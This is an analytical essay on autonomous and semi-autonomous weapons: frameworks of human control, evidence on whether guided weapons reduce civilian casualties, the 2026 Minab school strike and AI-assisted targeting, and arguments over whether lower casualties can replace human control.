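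A radar signal does not prove that its source is a lawful target. Sharkey and Brehm complain that users of radar-seeking weapons assume the target is an anti-aircraft site. Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, agrees that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radar stations, but argues that this limits where an armed force may lawfully use them and doesn't make the missiles themselves unlawful. The people who fire them have to know what else is transmitting nearby.

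Wood also reads the Pentagon's definition as covering anti-radiation missiles, whereas Scharre and Horowitz treat HARM, one such missile, as semi-autonomous. They all agree about what the missile does but disagree about whether it "selects" a target when it finds the radar that the crew intended it to hit.

### A loitering munition that finds its own target

The Israeli Harpy also attacks radars, but it has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of only 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The person launching it chooses the area to search and the type of radar to attack, but not a specific radar. The Harpy flies a search pattern and dives into a radar when it detects one that meets its criteria. In the version that Scharre and Horowitz describe, nobody knows which radar the Harpy has found or can stop the attack.

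Loitering munitions differ from homing missiles mainly in their longer flying time. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no better than a homing missile's. HARM, a homing missile, and the Harpy, a loitering munition, look for the same sort of signal. But the person who fires HARM decides to attack a particular radar, while the person who launches a Harpy decides to attack any radar of a certain type that transmits within a large area over the next few hours.

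The United States has been wary of such weapons. The navy never used the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in combat and gave it up in the 1990s. The missile flew towards an enemy ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. A later weapon, LOCAAS, could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought it was too likely to hit the wrong target, especially on longer missions over larger areas. A data link would have let operators check the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

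A weapon can search for a long time without endangering civilians. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine that lay on the deep seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It could wait far longer than a Harpy can fly, but it ignored ships on the surface, there were no civilian submarines for it to hit, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Its designers relied mainly on its surroundings to protect civilians.

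In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find only one loitering munition of this type in operation, the Harpy, which Israel had sold to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The market for loitering munitions has since grown. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) noted more producers in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, and the European Defence Agency magazine article *Shelter from the swarm* reported that 18 EU countries are working together to buy and develop loitering munitions. This growth is a poor measure of how many weapons find their own targets, because the term "loitering munition" also covers drones whose operators pick each target on a video screen. SIPRI lists the two types separately for this reason.

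### The drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones mostly belong to the second type, but once the operator has picked a target and locked the drone onto it, software can now fly the last stretch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, put the usual range for recognising a target in combat at about 1 kilometre, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Automatic navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.

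CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack and could override the software. But one purpose of automatic guidance is to let the drone carry on when jamming cuts its link to the operator, who then can't override it. In its last few hundred metres, a drone like this may be much like a homing missile, in that a person has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack.

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, the first operation of its kind. People controlled the machines remotely, though press accounts of robot battles can suggest more autonomy than there was. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they wanted to automate as much as possible while keeping a person in the decision to engage. An article about Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in EDA's magazine has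 the phrase "nothing without human control" in its headline. Neither source rules out exceptions, and CSIS's evidence runs only to about the end of 2024. Wood, writing in 2026, describes broad use of "increasingly autonomous systems" by both sides but does not claim that most of them choose their own targets.

### Sharkey's five levels of control

The three-way division of "in", "on" and "out of" the loop treats a pilot who studies a target for an hour and an operator who taps "approve" as the same. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, divides control more finely:

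1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack without human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal and would accept level 2 if the operator has enough time and quiet to consider whether any target on the list is lawful. Ranking the list makes such consideration less likely, because a hurried operator will tend to choose the first target. He rejects the other three levels.

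The reasons are psychological. People think quickly and automatically when they do routine tasks, and more slowly and deliberately when they face a difficult decision. Stress and time pressure disrupt slow thinking. When people think fast, they suppress doubt and tend to accept whatever a computer suggests. They also build a story from the evidence in view and ignore what is missing. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy fighter until somebody glances around and sees the wolf attacking his goats.

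Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that approval is a weak safeguard against a machine's mistakes, but it does not show that level 3 leads to more wrong attacks overall. That also depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often unaided people are.

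Sharkey's objection to level 4 is also partly psychological, since a short time to veto strengthens all these biases. His other reason is legal. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt, whereas a veto system defaults to attack if the operator hesitates. He rejects level 5 because no human takes part in selecting the target or starting the attack, and he and Brehm argue that such weapons could not comply with the law.

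Sharkey's five levels of control work less well for weapons that people choose to fire but can't call back. His full description of level 1 includes complete awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly, which are the conditions ICRAC set in 2014. Planners who deliberated for a week about a bridge and then dropped a satellite-guided bomb on it would meet the short definition of level 1 but not the full one, and none of the other four levels describes what they did.

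Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for ICRAC, propose applying a slightly modified version of the levels more flexibly, through a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and how the weapon will carry out its task, and the "then" part sets the kind of human control that the law should require. Drafters could in principle require less control over an anti-missile gun on the open sea than over the same gun in a port.

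### Which definition rules out which weapon

The table compares the five weapons with Sharkey's levels, ICRAC's three conditions of 2014, and the three components of Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 definition. The Patriot is the only comparable weapon that Sharkey associates with a level, and he uses it to illustrate the dangers of level 4. The other placements are based on his short descriptions of the levels and how each weapon works.

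| Weapon | Sharkey's level | ICRAC's conditions, read literally | Horowitz and Scharre's definition | In use without controversy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb sent to fixed coordinates | 1, if planners deliberate | Usually fails: no full awareness, often no way to abort | Passes, if the planning is sound | Yes |
| Homing missile beyond visual range | 2 or 3 | Fails: seconds to deliberate, often no way to abort | Passes, if the pilot knows what the seeker will find | Yes |
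| Point defence on automatic | 4, but close to 5 for the first shot | Fails for each shot: no time to deliberate | Passes, with a trained and informed crew | Mostly |
| Anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar | 1 or 2 | Fails: no full awareness, normally no way to abort | Passes, if the crew has good reason to think the radar is military | Mostly |
| Loitering munition that finds its own target | 5 | Fails all three | Unclear | No |

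The last column is about the weapons themselves, not particular attacks, since people often object to particular attacks with guided bombs. Point defences are marked "mostly" because ICRAC and Human Rights Watch tolerated them but were wary of them. Their safety record is also uneven. A speaker at the Red Cross meeting said there had been no reports of civilian harm from C-RAM in 11 years, but another acknowledged that Iron Dome had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

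Loitering munitions that choose their own targets don't fit the phrase "used without controversy". The Pentagon decided that LOCAAS was too risky to field. Scharre and Horowitz named wide-area loitering munitions as the most likely autonomous weapons of the near future, so they are part of the problem that a rule on human control is supposed to address. It's also hard to tell whether they would pass the 2015 definition, which Horowitz and Scharre derived from a survey of current practice that left out loitering munitions. The person who launches a Harpy makes a conscious decision and may know a good deal about the area, but the definition doesn't settle whether that is "sufficient information" about a target that nobody has yet found.

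Point defence is the hardest case for a demanding definition because no improvement to the equipment would give a ship's crew time to deliberate about each incoming missile. An armed force could bring its bombing closer to ICRAC's conditions, at some expense, by putting data links on its bombs and watching each target until impact, or by giving pilots better sensors. Sharkey's levels have the same problem with point defence. Unlike ICRAC's conditions, they distinguish the satellite-guided bomb from the Harpy, but they place the ship's gun in the rejected group with the Harpy.

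If drafters instead applied the conditions to the decision to switch the gun on, the gun could pass. But someone launching a Harpy can also think carefully beforehand, so the Harpy could pass too unless the rule also limited how far and how long a weapon may search. Scharre and Horowitz themselves list features that affect a weapon's risk, including whether it moves, how large an area it covers, how cluttered the surroundings are and whether it attacks objects or people. None of the three definitions in the table limits any of these features.

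## When a weapon can be said to reduce civilian casualties

One premise of Horowitz and Scharre's argument is that some weapons in accepted use make civilian casualties less likely. They don't say in their 2015 paper what they are comparing these weapons with, though their 2014 praise of guided munitions suggests that they had older, unguided bombs in mind. Compared with a different alternative, the same weapon may kill more civilians.

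### The choice of baseline

The CBU-105 is an American bomb whose 40 charges each search for an armoured vehicle. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group in Geneva, compares it with a bomb that scatters its charges unguided. In an attack on a column of tanks, the CBU-105 would pose less risk to people living nearby.

But a commander has other options. Infantry with anti-tank missiles could look at each vehicle before firing. Whether they would kill fewer civilians than the bomb depends on how well they can see and how much danger they are in. The commander could also wait for the tanks to leave the village, after which even a crude bomb might kill no civilians. Or the commander could decide not to attack, which would avoid any deaths from an attack but leave the tanks able to kill people.

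The right baseline depends on the decision. An official choosing which bomb to buy should compare bombs. A commander planning an attack should also compare tactics, because the rule on precautions covers methods as well as weapons. A government deciding whether to strike at all should compare striking with not striking. The unguided bomb is usually the easiest baseline to improve on, but it is the wrong one for an armed force that would never have dropped unguided bombs on that target.

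### Harm per strike and total harm

Suppose an air force with unguided bombs makes 100 strikes in a campaign and kills an average of 2 civilians per strike, for a total of 200. It then buys guided bombs, which kill an average of 0.5 civilians per strike. Because each strike now looks much safer, commanders approve 500 of them and kill 250 civilians, 50 more than before. In this example, guided bombs lower the total only if the air force makes fewer than 400 strikes.

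The extra strikes may achieve something, such as ending the war sooner, so the higher total doesn't prove the guided bombs were a mistake. Accurate weapons can also reduce the number of strikes needed. Conetta (2017) estimates that destroying a target may now take an eighth as many aircraft and 2 per cent as many weapons as in the Vietnam era. But he counts more than 70,000 American bombs dropped on Afghanistan since 2001 and more than 150,000 on Iraq and Syria. He concludes that the capacity to reduce harm doesn't necessarily determine how much harm a war does.

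There is some evidence that better weapons lead to more attacks. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, describes a moral hazard in which drones kept American soldiers out of danger and so encouraged officials to use them. The Obama administration authorised strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of the Bush administration, and averaged one every 5.4 days. Obama later worried that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy". Accuracy alone can't explain the tenfold increase, because the safety of American crews probably mattered at least as much and armed drones were still new under Bush.

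Cost can have the same effect. Bales and Mutschler report in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched more than 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022, and that over a third hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats and waterworks. They argue that commanders would have considered carpet-bombing most of these places with unguided bombs a waste, and that precision weapons made the attacks worth the money. They infer this from the pattern of targets and cite no record of what the planners thought. If they are right, the unguided bomb is the wrong baseline for the raids on these sites, because most of those raids would not have happened without guided bombs.

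### Evidence on guided weapons

There is a strong case that guidance reduces civilian casualties when guided and unguided weapons are used against the same target. A bomb that lands closer to its target can carry less explosive, and the attacker needs fewer bombs. According to The Conversation, even the small Hellfire missile has a blast radius of several metres, and light cloud can disrupt its guiding laser. But few seriously dispute that a guided bomb aimed at a weapons depot endangers fewer people nearby than a salvo of unguided ones.

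It is harder to find out how many civilians guided weapons have saved in real wars. An article in Armed Forces Journal makes the case for airpower with two sets of figures. Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO's 78-day bombing of Serbia during the 1999 Kosovo war killed fewer than 500 civilians. In Iraq, the monitoring group Iraq Body Count attributed about 9,500 of some 85,000 civilian deaths through 2008 to airstrikes, and only 2.6 per cent of civilian deaths since 2005.

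The Kosovo figure has no comparison group, because nobody knows how many civilians the same campaign would have killed with unguided bombs. The Iraqi figures are shares of all deaths, so the share from airstrikes falls whenever killing on the ground increases, even if the bombing is no safer. After 2005, Iraqi insurgents and militias killed civilians in very large numbers. Neither the Kosovo figure nor the Iraqi figures separate guided from unguided weapons.

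Two comparisons of drones with crewed aircraft are less encouraging. Kelly's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* quotes the summary of a classified study of Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, which found that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement. The Council on Foreign Relations, using averages from three monitoring organisations, also found far more civilian deaths from drone strikes. It suggested that the likely reason was that accurate missiles hit people whom analysts had misidentified.

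Both findings may partly reflect different missions. If drone crews more often hunted individuals in villages while pilots more often supported troops in open country, drones would have a worse record even with equally good weapons and analysts. The comparisons also provide little evidence about the effect of guidance, because drones and crewed aircraft both commonly fire guided weapons. But they are evidence against assuming that a strike must be safer for civilians if the missile is accurate and the aircraft can watch its target for hours.

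Raman and colleagues have the most careful estimate, which concerns a change in the rule for approving American strikes. Under Bush, officials could approve a strike with "reasonable certainty", a standard that tolerated some civilian deaths. Obama's officials raised the standard to "near certainty" that they had identified the target correctly and that no civilians would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

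The researchers used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record of strikes in Pakistan from 2002 to 2019 to look for a sudden change in civilian deaths when officials began applying the new standard. This method, regression discontinuity, uses the strikes just before the new standard as a baseline for those just after it. They estimate that the standard prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or about 2 casualties per strike, and some 320 deaths in all.

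The method cannot easily separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The start date is also unclear. Obama announced the policy in May 2013, but the researchers place its start 18 to 30 months earlier, partly on the word of officials who ran it and had an interest in its looking successful. Even so, two casualties per strike is a large effect for a change in approval rules that left the weapon, an armed drone, the same.

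### Evidence on missile defence

For missile defence, the natural baseline is clear because the shell would land without the gun or interceptor. The enemy also largely decides how often a point defence fires, so its owners have less opportunity to cancel out the benefit by using it more.

In its 2018 paper, the United States gave no casualty figures for the C-RAM gun. It argued that the gun gives troops more time to develop a considered response. Soldiers under fire have little time to check for civilians before shooting back, so stopping the shells may protect people who live near the enemy's mortar. That is plausible, but to measure the benefit, somebody would have to compare how troops with and without the gun responded to similar attacks. The speaker at the 2016 Red Cross meeting who knew of no civilian harm from C-RAM in 11 years was talking about people the gun might have hurt, so that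 statement can't be used to estimate how many it saved.

Interception rates can also lead to overestimates of the lives saved. Suppose militants fire 100 rockets, 70 towards empty fields and 30 towards a town where sirens and shelters limit deaths to an average of 0.1 per rocket that lands. A defence that stops 90 per cent of the rockets heading for the town saves 2.7 lives on average. Applying the same interception and death rates to all 100 rockets would give 9. An accurate estimate would also subtract anyone killed by falling debris.

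A defensive system's effect on civilian casualties depends partly on whom it defends. C-RAM guards military bases, so most of the people it directly protects are soldiers, while Iron Dome protects Israeli towns. These systems may also affect the wider war. A government whose towns are safe may feel less pressure to invade the place the rockets come from, or it may find a long war easier to bear. Missile defences plausibly spare civilians, but nobody can tell how many from interception rates alone.

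### The American case in 2018

The working paper was the fullest official statement of the argument that autonomy can protect civilians. It drew on existing military practice to describe five ways of doing so:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves, as many anti-aircraft rounds do when they miss.
- AI can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians, hospitals and cultural sites they would have overlooked.
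- Software can estimate the likely harm from an attack in minutes, where planners once needed hours or days.
- Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate and allow smaller warheads. One missile then under development, the DAGR, was to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target.
- Robots can scout ahead of soldiers, who then have less need to shoot quickly in self-defence.

In a paper, the United States said that computerised weapons "have been shown to reduce risks of harm" to civilians, but supported this with examples of technology rather than casualty counts. Its most famous example was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is strong evidence that guided bombs can hit targets such as bridges and that attackers need fewer of them. It is only indirect evidence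 about harm to civilians, because the paper doesn't include the number killed in the earlier raids.

The United States (2020) put the same five ideas to the expert group again and proposed that the group catalogue examples. The 2018 paper cited Project Maven, then a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, later supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The 2018 paper predicted that faster software would let planners assess the risk to civilians more often, but in Iran the military used much of the extra speed to attack more targets.

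### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used the human soldier as his baseline. From the late 2000s he argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, without claiming that they would be perfect. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is identified. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine information from several sensors faster than a person can, and it need not distort that information to fit prior expectations. As evidence of how human soldiers behave, Arkin cited surveys in which some American soldiers in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians.

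In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS argued that it makes little sense to ban weapons based on today's technology, and asked whether the sensors that help driverless cars avoid pedestrians might be useful in weapons.

Technology has improved, and the objection that machines could never recognise civilian objects looks weaker than it did. But experience in war has mostly been with AI that advises people, and the results are mixed. In September 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) described an American special operations analyst whose chatbot had invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship, a mistake that a frightened or vengeful soldier would not have made. Arkin's list of human failings is accurate, but machines have failings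 too, and a fair comparison has to include both. To test his claim, researchers would need to compare machines and soldiers in the same situations, and neither war reporting nor laboratory scores provide that comparison.

A machine that makes fewer mistakes per shot than a soldier could still kill more civilians if it takes many more shots. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, uses the popular analogy with driverless cars to suggest that autonomous weapons might prove safer overall, then adds that autonomy also increases the possible volume of strikes. Driverless cars, by contrast, mostly replace journeys that people would have made anyway.

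### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media have given higher figures.

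The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its full report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Much of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

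The missiles that hit the school were accurate, and less accurate ones might have missed the children. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the United Nations mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring military compound explained the damage. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, saying its munitions were "very inaccurate". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and rang their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

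The fatal error was in the information about the target. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and about 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the old data to create the coordinates.

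The software's role is disputed. The site went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg, whose investigation Torpey reports, that some staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records. It was unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

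Both accounts could be true, because software can do everything its maker promised while its users trust it to do something else. Just Security's analysis suggests that a system like Maven would not have created the error but might have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly caught some. So a machine could have helped, as Albergotti's sources suggested in March when they said an internet search might have prevented the disaster. The feature's later success doesn't show that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier.

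Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti wrote that it scanned and summarised documents.

People made the decision to attack. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final call, and no account of the strike suggests otherwise. Sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in their databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". American forces were hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time for further checks. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent in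 recent years, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the launch.

The United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, saying that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the findings.

The Minab strike is a strong argument against treating guidance as proof that a weapon protects civilians. It does not count against the ship's gun, because people choose a Tomahawk's target.

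An average can hide a disaster like this one. 157 deaths over 13,500 strikes is about one for every 86 strikes, which would look like an excellent record if nobody else had died. In the earlier invented campaign, by contrast, strikes on wrong targets could account for most of the average. Suppose its figure of 0.5 civilian deaths per guided strike covers only bystanders near correctly chosen targets. If one strike in 50 hits the wrong building and kills 50 people, wrong targets add one death per strike, and the average rises to about 1.5. Better guidance could reduce bystander deaths, but not the larger number of deaths caused by bad intelligence.

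### Whether the benefit belongs to the weapon or to its use

Some protective features belong to the weapon itself, not to how it is used. A round that destroys itself in the air is safer for people below, whoever fires it. A 10-pound warhead can't level an apartment block. The CAPTOR mine did not attack surface ships, even if its owners were careless about where they laid it.

Accuracy helps attackers hit whatever they have chosen, so its effect on civilians depends on the target. Russia's precise strikes on Ukrainian power substations leave nearby apartments standing, but Bales and Mutschler argue that the strikes are meant to deprive the residents of heat, light and water. In Syria, Saudi and Emirati aircraft flew under American targeting rules and control and kept more closely to military targets than in Yemen. Attacks on civilian targets in Yemen fell for a time when international scrutiny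 increased, and rose again when United Nations monitoring weakened.

Bales and Mutschler attribute such differences to political systems, with democracies showing more restraint. This claim is hard to test because they explain the enormous civilian toll of Israel's war in Gaza partly by the erosion of Israeli democracy, which lets a counterexample count as support. They have better evidence that the same air forces behave differently under different controls. It fits the Pakistani study, in which stricter approval standards made drone strikes much less deadly to civilians. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command likewise tightened its targeting procedures and expanded AI checks of its intelligence after Minab. These changes improve the choice of targets without altering the missile.

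Against the same, correctly chosen target, a guided weapon will usually kill fewer bystanders than an unguided one. Whether it reduces civilian casualties in a war also depends on who picks the targets, how well they check them, how often they attack and what they would have done without the weapon. The benefit of point defences, which fire only at what comes near them, depends less on these choices, though their users still have to keep them away from civilian air traffic.

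A rule that excluded weapons for reducing civilian casualties would face this difficulty. If it judged weapons by type and accepted guidance as evidence that they reduce casualties, it could exclude the model of missile that hit the school. If it judged each use by its effect, nobody could be sure whether the exclusion applied until after the attack, and often only the government that carried out the attack would have the evidence.

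## Whether fewer civilian deaths can replace human control

Suppose independent investigators established that, over the course of a war, an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than anything else the army could have used. Its operators have little control over it, because it selects what to attack once they switch it on. Whether this lack of control still counts against the weapon depends on why people wanted human control.

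Human control over weapons may matter only for its results, in which case it is like a ship's lookout, whom nobody would miss if radar did the job better. Or it may also matter for other reasons, just as many defendants would want to keep a human judge even if software convicted fewer innocent people.

### Control as a means

The legal scholar Tim McFarland defends something like the lookout view in *Autonomous weapons and human control*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog whose posts the ICRC does not necessarily endorse. McFarland concludes that because people write the software that determines when an autonomous weapon attacks, the software is itself a way for people to exercise control, even if nobody is watching when the weapon fires. An army that uses such a weapon replaces a decision that someone makes during the attack with a decision process that people specified earlier.

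McFarland understands meaningful human control as whatever human or technical measures ensure that an operation turns out as the commander intended and the law requires. On this view, a person only sometimes has to supervise the weapon.

One reader of the post asked how programmers could control a weapon that learns. McFarland answered that developers would have to limit what it could learn and verify those limits. He acknowledged that nobody had settled whether each significant new behaviour would need a fresh legal review. Another reader asked what was "meaningful" about such control. The question is fair, because people may have written the software badly, and the officer who switches the weapon on may not understand it. McFarland replied that one has to assess all the controls on a weapon together. That is reasonable, but it means that human authorship of the software does little by itself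 to establish meaningful control.

The United States reaches a similar position by arguing from existing law. At an online meeting in May 2025, American delegates said that the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", then in the draft text, was new and that neither treaty nor customary law contains such a rule (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). In their view, control is one of several measures that help armed forces obey IHL. Australia agreed that control is a means of compliance and not a separate requirement, though it accepted the phrase as a compromise. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

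The United States is right that IHL does not explicitly require human control. Britain conceded this at the 2025 meeting, but argued that people cannot comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. The ICRC similarly said in September 2026 that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC derives this from existing rules, which oblige attackers to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The United States also holds that IHL requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, so the two positions are closer in practice than the argument about wording suggests.

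Governments can add to existing law. Austria said so in 2025, citing the cluster munitions treaty as an example of states creating new rules to deal with a humanitarian problem. Even if the American reading of IHL is correct, it leaves open whether a new instrument should require human control.

Even people who value human control only as a means to other ends have reasons not to accept fewer civilian deaths as a substitute. IHL applies to each attack separately. A weapon could halve civilian deaths over a year and still kill 40 civilians in one attack for a trivial military gain, and its good record would not make that attack lawful. IHL also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon could kill them without adding to its count of civilian deaths.

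### Control as an end

Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued in 2016 that a decision to kill requires "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. A person can also feel the weight of the decision and hold back out of empathy. A machine does not understand the value of a life or what its loss means, so on their account, letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity. The governments they quote include Germany, which called human control over the decision to kill "indispensable", and Chile, which called it an "ethical imperative".

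Part of this argument is still about results, since judgement and empathy can prevent deaths, but the claim about dignity is not. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a human. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) quotes Heyns and many other critics in order to answer them.

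One of these critics, the philosopher and ICRAC co-founder Asaro, makes a legal version of the argument. He holds that IHL presupposes human combatants because its drafters designed it to govern people's conduct. If he is right, the law may lack an explicit control requirement only because nobody in 1977 saw a need for one. This is a good reply to the United States, but not a decisive one, because drafters take many things for granted without making them compulsory.

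The critics disagree about whether saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of control. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus says one could oppose even a technologically perfect killer robot that fully complied with the law. Robert Sparrow regards autonomous weapons as wrong in themselves but accepts that there would be "a strong consequentialist case" for using them if they killed fewer civilians than human troops. Duncan Purves and two colleagues object that machines cannot act for the right reasons, but they think cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override that objection.

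Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, which would make the lack of control enough for a ban. The text the GGE adopted in September was closer to the other view. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but negotiators cut a reference to ethical considerations. Turkey wanted the record to be clearer still, and its delegate stated that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

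Accountability matters on both views. Punishing people for war crimes may prevent later ones, and the families of the dead are owed an explanation whether or not it does. Human Rights Watch and IHRC point out that nobody can punish a weapon. They add that an operator without real control would escape liability for what the weapon did, as would a commander who could neither prevent its actions nor punish it. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability requires meaningful human control.

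Dignity and accountability often appear together in the case against autonomous weapons, but they apply to different weapons.

### An interceptor that destroys only missiles

The dignity argument is that a machine should not choose which people die. An interceptor that attacks only missiles makes no such choice. Its debris might kill someone on the ground, but the software would not have selected that person, and anti-aircraft fire has always carried this risk.

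Requiring a sailor to approve each shot would therefore not protect anyone's dignity, and it could get the crew killed. For the same practical reason, Singapore's delegate objected in September 2026 to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation.

Accountability is still an issue, because an interceptor designed to destroy only missiles can malfunction. If debris falls on a fishing village, or the system mistakes an airliner for a threat, investigators will want to know who set the firing zones, who checked the air traffic and who approved the software. A navy can answer these questions without having a person approve each shot, if it keeps good records of the decisions made before the attack.

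### An anti-tank weapon in an empty desert

In a desert with no civilians, a weapon that searches for tanks saves no civilian lives compared with a crude bomb, because neither would kill any civilians. An army may prefer the weapon for military reasons, but it cannot justify weak control by the number of civilians saved.

The dignity argument has some force here because the software detects a vehicle, but the crew inside die without anyone having chosen them individually. Campaigners mostly want to prohibit weapons that target people, as Human Rights Watch did in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) statement. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Read strictly,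 Türk's wording might include the anti-tank weapon, since destroying a tank usually kills its crew.

Heller's counterexample is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for a tank's radar signature after launch. It reduces the crew to a signal in much the same way, and few people have called it an affront to the crew's dignity. The crew are also combatants whom the enemy may lawfully attack at almost any time. The objection becomes stronger if the crew have climbed out of the tank and are trying to surrender. A weapon that recognises only tanks would not hold fire, as a person watching them could. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood acknowledges the problem of surrendering crews and of wounded soldiers lying near vehicles, but doesn't think it is insurmountable.

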